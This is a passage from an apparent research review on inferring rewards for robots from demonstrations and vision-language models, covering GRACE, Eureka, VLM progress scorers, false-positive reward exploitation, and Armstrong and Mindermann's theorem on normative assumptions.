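Zandonati and colleagues' planner scores a program by comparing what the demonstrator did with what else they could have done, whereas GRACE only checks whether the program separates expert states from negative ones. Two programs that do this equally well therefore get the same score from GRACE. In one BabyAI task, the expert opens two doors in a fixed order, and GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a negative example with the doors opened in the wrong order would fix this.

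With eight expert demonstrations per task, GRACE's programs perfectly separated new expert states from negative ones in all 20 BabyAI tasks. Agents trained on a single program for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, succeeded 31% of the time, even with 2,000 demonstrations per task. The comparison with GAIL gives GRACE an advantage because its programs read a grid that identifies each kind of object by number, while GAIL's reward model had to interpret images.

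Three of the 20 tasks were new, so the language model couldn't have seen their rewards in its training text. Two of them are weak tests of GRACE, because even agents trained on the true reward almost always failed. On the third, opening the door that matches a key's colour, GRACE's agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward, which was GRACE's largest shortfall on any task.

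In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the agents had to make simulated bodies walk or hop. Their average returns were:

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

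GRACE beat GAIL on every task when GAIL had few demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, GAIL beat GRACE on the humanoid, the task whose observations contain the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble interpreting so many of them. Each task took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

The third test used recordings of people setting timers and stopwatches on Android phones, with 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. GRACE's programs again separated expert from negative states perfectly. But the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so they provide little information about how a correct timer differs from a wrong one. The timer program does compare the duration on the screen with the one in the instruction, a check the language model probably added from its general knowledge.

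### What a person can check in the code

Sapora and colleagues print the timer program, and a few minutes' reading is enough to find two decisions that a user might want to change. The program gives the full reward as soon as the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user means by "set a timer". The program also assumes one minute if it can't find a duration in the instruction. A neural network could behave in the same ways, but a user couldn't see this by reading its weights.

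The printed Hopper program is harder to read because its inputs are numbered sensor readings without names. A comment wrongly describes a strong bonus for negative values of the first two readings, which are typical of the expert. The code doubles the negative value and adds it to the reward, which lowers the reward. A reader can find this error by checking the code, but can't tell from the code whether the reward describes good hopping.

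Code in a restricted logical form allows stronger checks. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses a solver to verify specifications for each subtask, which gives guarantees that testing against demonstrations can't.

### Reward code without demonstrations

The best-known system for writing rewards as code, Eureka from 2023, uses no demonstrations. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), its language model reads a task description and the simulator's source code and writes reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one, and the language model improves the rewards using a text summary of the training statistics. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that the search takes a lot of computation because every round includes full training runs.

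Eureka also solves a different problem from GRACE. It ranks its rewards by an existing measure of success, so a reward only has to help the robot learn and needn't describe what anyone wants. To use Eureka for the cup task, someone would first have to write a function that scores how well the robot carried the cup, taking the laptop into account. IRL is supposed to infer that function.

Some successors to Eureka improve the feedback, as *RDA* (2026) does by analysing visual recordings of the robot's attempts, whereas Eureka relies on reward statistics. Others work without a ready-made measure of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a system for a racing agent in which a vision-language model describes pairs of clips, a language model picks the better one, and a person comments on the overall winner. In a Eureka-style baseline in *Agentic Robot Creation through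 Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra builds its own test of success, then writes rewards to pass it. If the model misunderstands the task, the test can contain the same mistake as the reward. Demonstrations are one source of evidence that doesn't come from the model.

### A feature that only this person cares about

In one of the FLEX tests, a robot carries coffee past a laptop, a phone and a wooden bowl, and the experimenters count the bowl as irrelevant. Suppose the bowl is an heirloom and the user wants the coffee kept away from it. If the user says so, the problem is easy, since Hwang and colleagues' masks kept every relevant element when the instruction was clear. Otherwise, the language model has to infer the preference from the behaviour, and its general knowledge suggests that the bowl doesn't matter. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation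 Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, and Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE works only where the language model's prior agrees with the desired behaviour.

The robot could ask the person what they prefer. Peng, Bobu and colleagues' system does this when the entropy of the language model's guesses exceeds 1.0. Guesses of 40%, 30% and 30% have an entropy of 1.09, so the robot asks. If the model gives 90% to electronics, 5% to the bowl and 5% to something else, the entropy is 0.39 and the robot goes ahead with the wrong preference, because the rule detects only uncertainty. In their study with 12 people, asking helped with preferences that nobody could guess, such as a favourite food.

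Hwang and colleagues come closest to testing the heirloom case in their experiment with vague instructions, where some simulated users wanted the mug close to the laptop. They report only an average over all six preferences, so we can't tell whether the method did worse on the unusual ones.

### A variable with no name

Some preferences concern things that are hard to put into words, such as the rhythm of a movement. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues relied on the demonstrations for these and used the language model only to pick out objects. ALGAE and GRACE need a feature that code can compute, which excludes some things that are easy to name. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", because it's hard to write a program that finds a cat in an image. They suggest letting the reward program call an image classifier.

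If the variables have no names but are available as numbers, the language model can still search for patterns. GRACE did this in MuJoCo by writing code to compare the statistics of expert and negative states, and its return in Hopper was within about 3% of the return from the true reward. In such cases, the result depends more on the data than on what the model knows about people.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) measured how much names contribute to programs that predict how an environment works, rather than its rewards. Replacing meaningful names with uninformative labels made the main system perform worse in every environment. A rival system that could also see the hidden states had a smaller drop in performance, and sometimes did better without the names, perhaps because a suggestive name can mislead. Some prior knowledge remained after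 the names were removed, since the main system's output still mentioned MiniGrid, the software that the test environments came from, in 48 of 50 runs.

A person can also teach a feature without naming it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people corrected a robot's movements near a laptop, and all the models learned to react to the place where the laptop had been instead of to the laptop itself. When the demonstrations changed the laptop's position instead of the robot's movements, one of the models learned a feature close to the true one.

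## Can a vision-language model judge whether a physical task is going well?

When a reward depends on something in a camera image that code can't easily detect, a vision-language model can compute the reward from the image. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods that do this. Most estimate *progress*, meaning how far along the task is, because a single yes or no at the end of an attempt doesn't show which of the robot's moves helped. Some use a pretrained model as it is, and others train it further on robot videos.

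The survey also separates several things a test can measure: whether a score rises during a successful video, whether it depends on the instruction, whether it matches human ratings, and whether a robot learns from it. A robot can improve with a reward that tracks progress badly, and it may fail to learn from an accurate score that is too slow or too jumpy.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

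CLIP (2021) turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. It was trained on pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs have embeddings that point in similar directions. The simplest visual reward is the cosine of the angle between the embedding $f_I(s)$ of the current image and the embedding $f_T(g)$ of the goal description. Most of this similarity is unrelated to progress on the task, since any picture of a robot in a kitchen matches any sentence about a robot in a kitchen to some degree.

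In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues proposed measuring the image along the direction that leads from a generic reference text $b$ to the goal text:

$$r(s) = \frac{\big(f_T(g) - f_T(b)\big)\cdot f_I(s)}{\lVert f_T(g) - f_T(b)\rVert\;\lVert f_I(s)\rVert}.$$

Suppose an image's similarity to the goal text rises from 0.24 to 0.28 during the task, while its similarity to the reference text stays at 0.23. The difference between the two rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the reward becomes five times as large, whereas the similarity to the goal text alone grows by only a sixth.

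Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, subtract the similarity to the first image $s_0$ of the attempt instead:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\cos\big(f_I(s), f_T(g)\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(f_I(s), f_I(s_0)\big).$$

With the same goal similarities and a final image whose similarity to the first is 0.90, the score rises by 0.058. If the robot instead knocks the cup over, changing the image just as much without bringing it closer to the goal text, the score rises by 0.030. So in this example, the robot can earn about half of the reward for finishing the task just by changing the scene. Rewarding only the change in $\Phi$ from one frame to the next would be potential shaping, which leaves the best policy the same. Reward-Zero also adds a bonus that grows with $\Phi$ itself, so it doesn't have that guarantee.

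The test of $\Phi$ used only 24 images from six simulated episodes, taken when the task was 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% complete. The score rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, and throughout in only two of the six episodes. A slower method, in which a vision-language model first describes the image in words, got 12 of 18. Its descriptions sometimes included progress that had not happened, such as a "partially inserted" peg that was lying on the table. Reward-Zero then helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to reach a target faster, but only as an addition to a hand-written reward, so the experiment does not show that a robot can learn from the similarity alone.

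*VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) tested similarity rewards on ten sets of real robot recordings, nearly all with at least 200 successful demonstrations. It measured the rank correlation between each frame's score and its position in the recording, which is 1 if the score always rises. Plain CLIP similarity got between −0.13 and 0.11, and Rocamonde and colleagues' version between −0.23 and 0.10, so neither tracked progress. A small network trained on the same embeddings, one frame at a time, reached 0.25 on new recordings from its training environment. With memory of earlier frames, the network reached 0.77. The embeddings therefore contain useful information that the cosine similarity of a single frame doesn't capture.

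Ziakas and Russo also trained simulated robots from expert demonstrations with several different rewards. Policies trained with CLIP-based baselines or the simulator's own reward scored between 0.75 and 0.79, and those trained with VITA, which adapts to each video as it plays, scored 0.82. Policies trained on near-useless progress scores did about as well as those trained on the simulator's reward, which suggests that the choice of reward matters little when all the data come from experts.

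### Reading progress from the probability of one word

One could also ask a vision-language model what percentage of the task is complete. GVL, an earlier method, does this for frames in shuffled order, so that the model can't simply give later frames higher numbers. It works much better with Google's large Gemini models than with open-weight ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the smaller models understand the videos but are bad at producing numbers. Their method shows the model the video up to time $t$ with a statement that the robot completes the task, asks whether the statement is true, and reads off the probability of the answer "True":

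$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

TOPReward requires no training. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with frame order on 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks. GVL got 0.32 with the same model, and Robometer, which was trained to score robot videos, got 0.86. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on another collection of videos, GVL did better than TOPReward, getting 0.57 to its 0.43. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the format Google's interface imposes on the question.

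A score that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test, so Chen and colleagues also paired 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average of $r_t$ fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a typical probability of 19% with the right instruction and 0.6% with a wrong one. The score depends on the instruction, but 19% is a poor estimate of the chance of success for a task that the robot completed. The score is better used for ranking. In a test with 150 successes and 129 failures, a score built from several such probabilities ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time, and 96.5% with a larger Qwen model.

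Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm to copy 50 demonstrations per task, giving more weight to the steps where $r_t$ rose. The weight is $e^{0.2(r_t - r_{t-1})}$, with a maximum of 2, so a rise from −5 to −2 counts 1.8 times as much as a step with no change, and a fall from −2 to −5 counts 0.55 times as much. Over six tasks with ten attempts each, the robot earned 40.7 of 60 points, compared with 28.7 when it copied all the steps equally. This use of the score tolerates errors because the robot only imitates what people did, so it can't seek out situations that the model scores too highly.

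### Training a model to score robot videos

General-purpose models have been trained on few examples of robots failing, and most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The paper also cut successful videos short. It trained Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the resulting 45,072 examples, which were scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect).

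On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, down from 0.89 before this training. Among general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.69, GPT-5 0.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.85. GPT-5 mini had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues used it to filter out examples whose scores it disagreed with, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. When trained without the artificial failures, the 4-billion-parameter model had an error of 1.45, worse than its 1.03 before any training.

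Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm by trial and error, and its only reward was a score at the end of each attempt. The table gives the success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

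Gemini Robotics-ER is a Google model made for robotics, so the gap between the last two rows is evidence that training specifically on rewards helps. But both tasks are short and simple.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) wanted to score attempts while they were still under way. They took videos from 24 sources, including robots, people handling objects and simulators, and used elapsed time as the label, so a frame halfway through a successful video counts as 50% progress. This labeling takes no human effort, but a pause also counts as progress. The team trained three separate models from Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress, one decides whether the task is complete, and one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. Training reduced the average error of the progress estimates from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but barely changed the completion model's accuracy,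 which went from 69.2% to 69.4%.

Wu and colleagues used these scores to improve a simulated robot by reinforcement learning:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL without further training, completion | 57.6% ± 2.5 |
| Robometer | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| RoboReward | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
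| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the ± figures cover only variation between evaluations of the resulting policy, so another run could change the order. The test also left little room for improvement, because even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points. Still, TOPReward finished below the starting policy, even though it ordered video frames almost perfectly in its own tests. RoboReward also finished below it, but Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score finished attempts, and this test used it to give a score every ten steps.

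On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose which of the robot's own attempts to imitate. Successes in 60 trials rose from 23 to 34 for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 26 to 33 for stacking a can on a cube, from 28 to 37 for opening a drawer, and from 5 to 53 for pulling out a tissue. With scores from the original Qwen3-VL, successes rose to 57 for the tissue but fell to 19 for the can and 11 for the drawer. The original model's scores can therefore make a robot worse even when it uses them only to choose which attempts to imitate.

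### How a robot learns to exploit false positives

Lee and colleagues give examples of false positives, which are rewards for tasks that aren't done, from Gemini Robotics-ER. In one video, the robot failed to grasp the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave a score of 5 out of 5. When they asked for a description, it included the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. In another video, the robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down, and the model again gave 5 out of 5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual sequence of events from partial evidence, because its prior about what robots normally do next outweighs what the images show.

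Some false positives are fairly harmless. Suppose a model rewards a fraction $T$ of successes and a fraction $F$ of failures, whatever the robot did. A behaviour that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns, on average,

$$T\,p + F\,(1-p) = F + (T-F)\,p.$$

As long as $T$ is larger than $F$, a higher chance of success still means more reward. The errors add noise and slow learning, but they don't change which behaviour is best. Missed successes reduce the reward, but they don't change which behaviour is best either.

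False positives cause trouble when they are concentrated on particular behaviours. Suppose a robot that tries to put the monkey down succeeds 40% of the time and the model always recognises its failures, so its average reward is 0.4 per attempt. Suppose also that the robot can hold the monkey over the towel every time, and that the model mistakes this for success 60% of the time. Hovering then earns an average of 0.6, so learning favours it, and the robot hovers more reliably with practice.

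In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg. After every step, they asked Qwen3-VL whether the robot had finished, and they used the answers as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

One remedy is to count a "yes" only if the reward model gives it a high probability. *VLAW* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives in a check on 40 human-labelled videos. A threshold doesn't help, however, when the model is confident and wrong.

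### Demo2Reward: rewording the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues' own remedy, Demo2Reward, keeps the model and changes the question. It uses a few demonstrations (three in simulation, ten on a real robot) in which a label marks, for every frame, whether the task is complete. It works in four steps, all before the robot starts to learn:

1. Cut each demonstration off at every possible point. A demonstration with 100 frames gives 100 clips, and only those that end after completion count as successes.
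2. Ask one vision-language model, the critic, to judge the clips using the original instruction.
3. Show a second model the current instruction, one demonstration, the critic's error rates and five clips that it judged wrongly, and ask for a better instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it improves the objective, and return to step 3, 100 times in all.

The objective is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects plus 0.01 times the share of successes that it accepts. Because of the small factor, false positives lower the score far more than missed successes do. An instruction that rejects every unfinished clip but misses 93% of the successes scores 1.0007, while one that accepts every success and 1% of the unfinished clips scores exactly 1. An instruction that never gives a reward also scores 1. The search rarely moves on from such an instruction once it has found one, so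 Gumbsch and colleagues run the search ten times and take the best result.

| Simulated task | Successes accepted, before and after | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put can in its place | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put square nut on peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |
| Put round nut on peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |

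The false positives disappeared, but the search had used these same clips to choose the instruction. The clips are also all parts of successful demonstrations, so they don't include the strange failures a learning robot might discover. The learning results are better evidence. Across four simulated tasks, Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40% over the original instructions, while RoboReward achieved no meaningful success on any of them. A real robot arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-made measure of success, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

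Demo2Reward combines a prior from pretrained models with evidence from the task. The models supply a rough idea of what a finished task looks like and propose instructions that describe it, and Demo2Reward uses the labelled frames to choose among them. This resembles systems that propose goals and check them with a planner. But Demo2Reward keeps only the best instruction, so it has no measure of how uncertain the choice is. The labels also mark the moment of success, information that ordinary IRL doesn't have.

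With so few demonstrations, many instructions fit equally well, as rewards B and C did in the room with the cup. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine came to require a small green dot near the spout, apparently a marker that the simulator draws. One of the instructions for closing a box also required the gripper to have lifted the box off the table. Such cues go together with success in the simulator, but a real kitchen has no green dot, so a robot with this reward would never be rewarded there. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could overfit if the visual conditions change, and suggest using several camera angles or keeping the new wording close to the original.

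This strong sensitivity to wording is a weakness as well as an opportunity. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines cases in which vision-language models give the same robot video contradictory rewards when the instruction is only paraphrased.

### What the images don't show

Pretrained models encode a good deal about what finished tasks look like. Training hardly improved Wu and colleagues' completion model, probably because Qwen3-VL could already recognise common goals, and Chen and colleagues' scores separated successes from failures without any training. Most of the measured errors involve details too small to see in the images, past events, or contact.

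The simplest problem is the size of objects in the image. In Reward-Zero's peg task, the peg is about 2 centimetres long and takes up about 7 pixels of the image that CLIP receives, so it fits inside one of the patches CLIP divides the image into. A peg that is halfway in looks almost the same as one beside the hole.

Remembering earlier frames raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.77 in Ziakas and Russo's comparison because it supplied missing history. A single picture of a half-folded shirt could come from folding or unfolding. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that when a robot has to pick up several objects, the first and second pick can look nearly identical. If the relevant event happened before the part of the video the model receives, the model has to guess.

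Images don't record force or touch. A camera may not show whether a grip is firm or whether the monkey's weight rests on the towel, and those are the details the model got wrong in Lee and colleagues' examples. The survey therefore recommends adding force and touch sensors.

Preferences about how to do the task are missing for a different reason, which is that most of the questions don't cover them. RoboReward's scale depends only on the final state. If the robot carries the cup to the person, it gets 5 out of 5 whether it went around the laptop or directly over it. Rewards A, B and C all count both outcomes as the cup arriving, so this score can't distinguish the three rewards. Some of Demo2Reward's reworded instructions go further and tell the critic to ignore everything before the last frame.

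A user could add "keep away from the laptop" to the instruction and ask the model to judge the whole video. But Gumbsch and colleagues' critic sees only five frames per attempt. In a 30-second attempt, frames evenly spaced from start to finish are 7.5 seconds apart, so a 2-second pass over the laptop would fall between them 73% of the time. The user would also have to think of the laptop first. If the preference appears only in the user's demonstrations, a system still needs to infer it from the route.

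## Do pretrained models supply the normative assumptions that reward inference needs?

A system that infers a preference from someone's route has to assume something about how people turn preferences into routes. Most of the methods described so far assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, or close to it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour reveals nothing about a person's reward without any such assumption.

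### Planners and rewards

They model a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ is what the person wants. The *planner* $p$ is a function that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair is *compatible* with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer in the theorem knows $\pi$ exactly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up.

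Suppose a user carries coffee to a colleague, always goes round the laptop, and spills some coffee whenever the phone rings. Every pair in this table is compatible with that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but startles easily | Coffee arrives, laptop stays dry, no spills | Go round the laptop and spill nothing |
| Ignores the reward and always does what the user does | Zero for everything | Anything |
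| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the user would do, 0 for the rest | Copy the user, spills included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the user would do, 0 for the rest | Anything except what the user would do |
| Pursues the opposite of the reward, and startles easily | Coffee spilled, laptop soaked | Pour the coffee over the laptop |

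Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs *degenerate* because anyone can build them from $\pi$ alone. The last pair reverses both parts of the first, and the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define $-p$ by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$.

A planner that ignores its reward is compatible with every reward, so no reward can be excluded. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much a robot could lose as a result. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

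Moving the laptop separated reward B (avoid the laptop) from reward C (pass on the left), but it doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what the user would do wherever the laptop stands. Asking the user doesn't help either, because answering is also an action. A user with the last planner in the table would say that the laptop should stay dry, because that planner gets everything backwards.

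In Bayes' rule, the gap appears in the likelihood, which is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

Without a prior over planners, $P(p)$, this sum is undefined. Boltzmann rationality supplies one by giving all the probability to a single planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They see their result as a case of Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

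### Why simplicity does not help

Most people would reject the last four rows of the table at once. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would do the same. The usual formal measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs:

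1. Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Add an instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The output is the policy $\pi$.
3. Add an instruction that turns $\pi$ into a planner that ignores its input, and put a reward of zero next to it.

Both instructions are short in any ordinary programming language, so the result is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair. Similar steps produce the other two degenerate pairs. The reversed pair differs from the reasonable pair only by two sign changes, so it is about as simple.

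Suppose the policy alone takes 1,000,000 bits, the extra instructions that turn it into the degenerate pair take 200, and the reasonable pair takes 1,010,000. The degenerate pair is then 9,800 bits shorter than the reasonable pair, so the simplicity prior makes it $2^{9800}$ times as probable.

The claim that the reasonable pair is 10,000 bits longer than the policy is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, but they only argue that a reasonable pair is more complex. They think it is more complex because it has to specify the size of every mistake. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The prices alone aren't enough to work out how much of each one is bias.

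The conjecture may fail for some behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a grandmaster's moves may well contain a search for winning moves, so the policy would be no simpler than the reasonable pair. But the degenerate pairs would still be only a few bits more complex. A few bits can mean a factor of a thousand in probability, though whether a reward or its reverse gets that advantage depends on the choice of programming language.

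Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, since that planner takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one can get around this by dividing the situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair in each.

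### Kasparov at two chessboards

Stuart Russell, Ng's co-author on the early IRL paper, questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against IBM's computer Deep Blue in a match with $700,000 at stake. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

Armstrong agreed, but described sometimes trying to lose at chess to a young daughter without making it obvious, and failing because she missed the opportunity. So an explanation that is absurd for one game is true of another. An observer needs context to tell them apart, such as who is playing and whether the prize is in US dollars or Monopoly money. Both currencies are coloured paper, and the observer needs to know which one people care about.

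Armstrong then argued that language models can supply this knowledge. The argument has five premises:

1. Inferring goals from behaviour requires normative assumptions that behaviour cannot supply.
2. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about what someone wants and when someone has blundered.
3. Human writing contains these assumptions, stated or implied.
4. A language model trained on that writing absorbs them.
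5. A prompt can elicit them and apply them to a new description of behaviour.

Armstrong told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a suboptimal queen move and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When it was his young daughter, GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be sure, but that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

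This is weak evidence for the last two premises. The second prompt mentioned that Kasparov was trying to encourage the daughter to play, so most of the answer was already in the question. Both prompts also said that the move was suboptimal and named a better one, so GPT-3 didn't have to recognise the mistake.

### What the theorem still rules out

The theorem is still correct if all five premises are true. It concludes that an observer needs something beyond behaviour and a general preference for simplicity to infer a reward, and Armstrong's argument does not rely on those two alone.

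An explanation with probability $q$ can have a code of $-\log_2 q$ bits. If a language model gives "wants to win and sometimes errs" a probability of one half and "wants to lose and keeps failing" one in a million, their codes are 1 bit and about 20 bits long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem fails for a programming language with a very short name for the reasonable pair, and they exclude such languages as unreasonable. A language model is useful here because it is like one of those languages. Its short codes for ordinary human motives come from its training text, and a general rule about simplicity would not produce them.

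Observing what people write is not enough to supply the normative assumptions that reward inference needs, even though writing is behaviour too. A model trained on text learns to predict sentences such as "Kasparov wants to win", but the people who build the system still have to decide that such sentences are mostly true, a decision so modest that it is easy to overlook. The text would be the same in a world where all writers tried to mislead their readers about motives and failed.

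### What language models assume about mistakes

The absorbed assumptions also have to be right about how often people make mistakes, because an observer who overestimates people's competence can mistake blunders for intentions. Suppose a champion is playing for $700,000, and an observer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the champion wants to lose. The observer also thinks that someone who wants to lose plays a bad move half the time. If champions who want to win play such a move 5% of the time, two bad moves in a row raise the probability that the champion wants to lose to 1%. If the observer thinks they do so only 0.1% of the time, the same two moves raise it to 96%.

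Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found an overestimate of this kind. They asked five language models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose in nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the gambles that had the higher expected value. In a second experiment, they showed the models someone's choice between sets of sweets, such as one kind over two others together, and asked how strongly it showed that the person liked a particular sweet. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step.

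| Model | Predicted choices and expected-value rule | Predicted choices and real choices | Model's and people's inferences about liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the expected-value rule. The best models came much closer to the rule than the larger Llama model did, but hardly any closer to people's choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and matched people's choices better.

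The last column supports Armstrong, because the models interpret other people's choices almost exactly as people do. However, people interpret each other's choices as if everyone were nearly rational, although they are not. So the models have learned a shared but inaccurate assumption.

Overestimating how sensitive people are to differences between options distorts the rewards inferred from their choices. Suppose a traveller choosing between a direct train and one with a change, at the same price, takes the direct train 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. If every 10 francs of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing an option by 2.7, avoiding the change is worth about 14 francs to the traveller. An observer who thinks people are three times as sensitive would infer a value of less than 5 francs. Choices between trains at different prices could correct this estimate, but only if the observer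 uses them to estimate the traveller's sensitivity.

Later studies used newer models. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. With a fraction of two thirds, perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else all pick 0, but real players rarely do. If the others average 30, the winning number is about 20, and someone who picks 5, expecting the others to have thought it through, will lose.

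The first version of the study tested five models from 2024, and all but Llama generally picked lower numbers than people. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models in the published version. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models overestimated both first-year students and experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart".

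*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of business decisions, reports that models forecasting demand in stable markets overreact to recent sales, as people do, but less strongly. On average, the models' decisions are also closer to the optimum than people's.

Newer models aren't always better at reproducing people's biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 reproduced them best and the newer GPT-5 worst. In one of three conditions, GPT-5's predictions of how mental load changes the biases were negatively correlated with the changes in people (−0.77, though based on few data points). *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) acknowledges that models have become better at predicting people, but points out that agreement with people's choices doesn't show that the same mechanism produces them. A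 model that agrees with people for different reasons may stop agreeing in a new situation.

Models can also infer a preference where there is none. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, was told that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. It concluded every time that they preferred the first currency, although the larger amount would explain the choice. A planner that compared the two amounts would not make this mistake.

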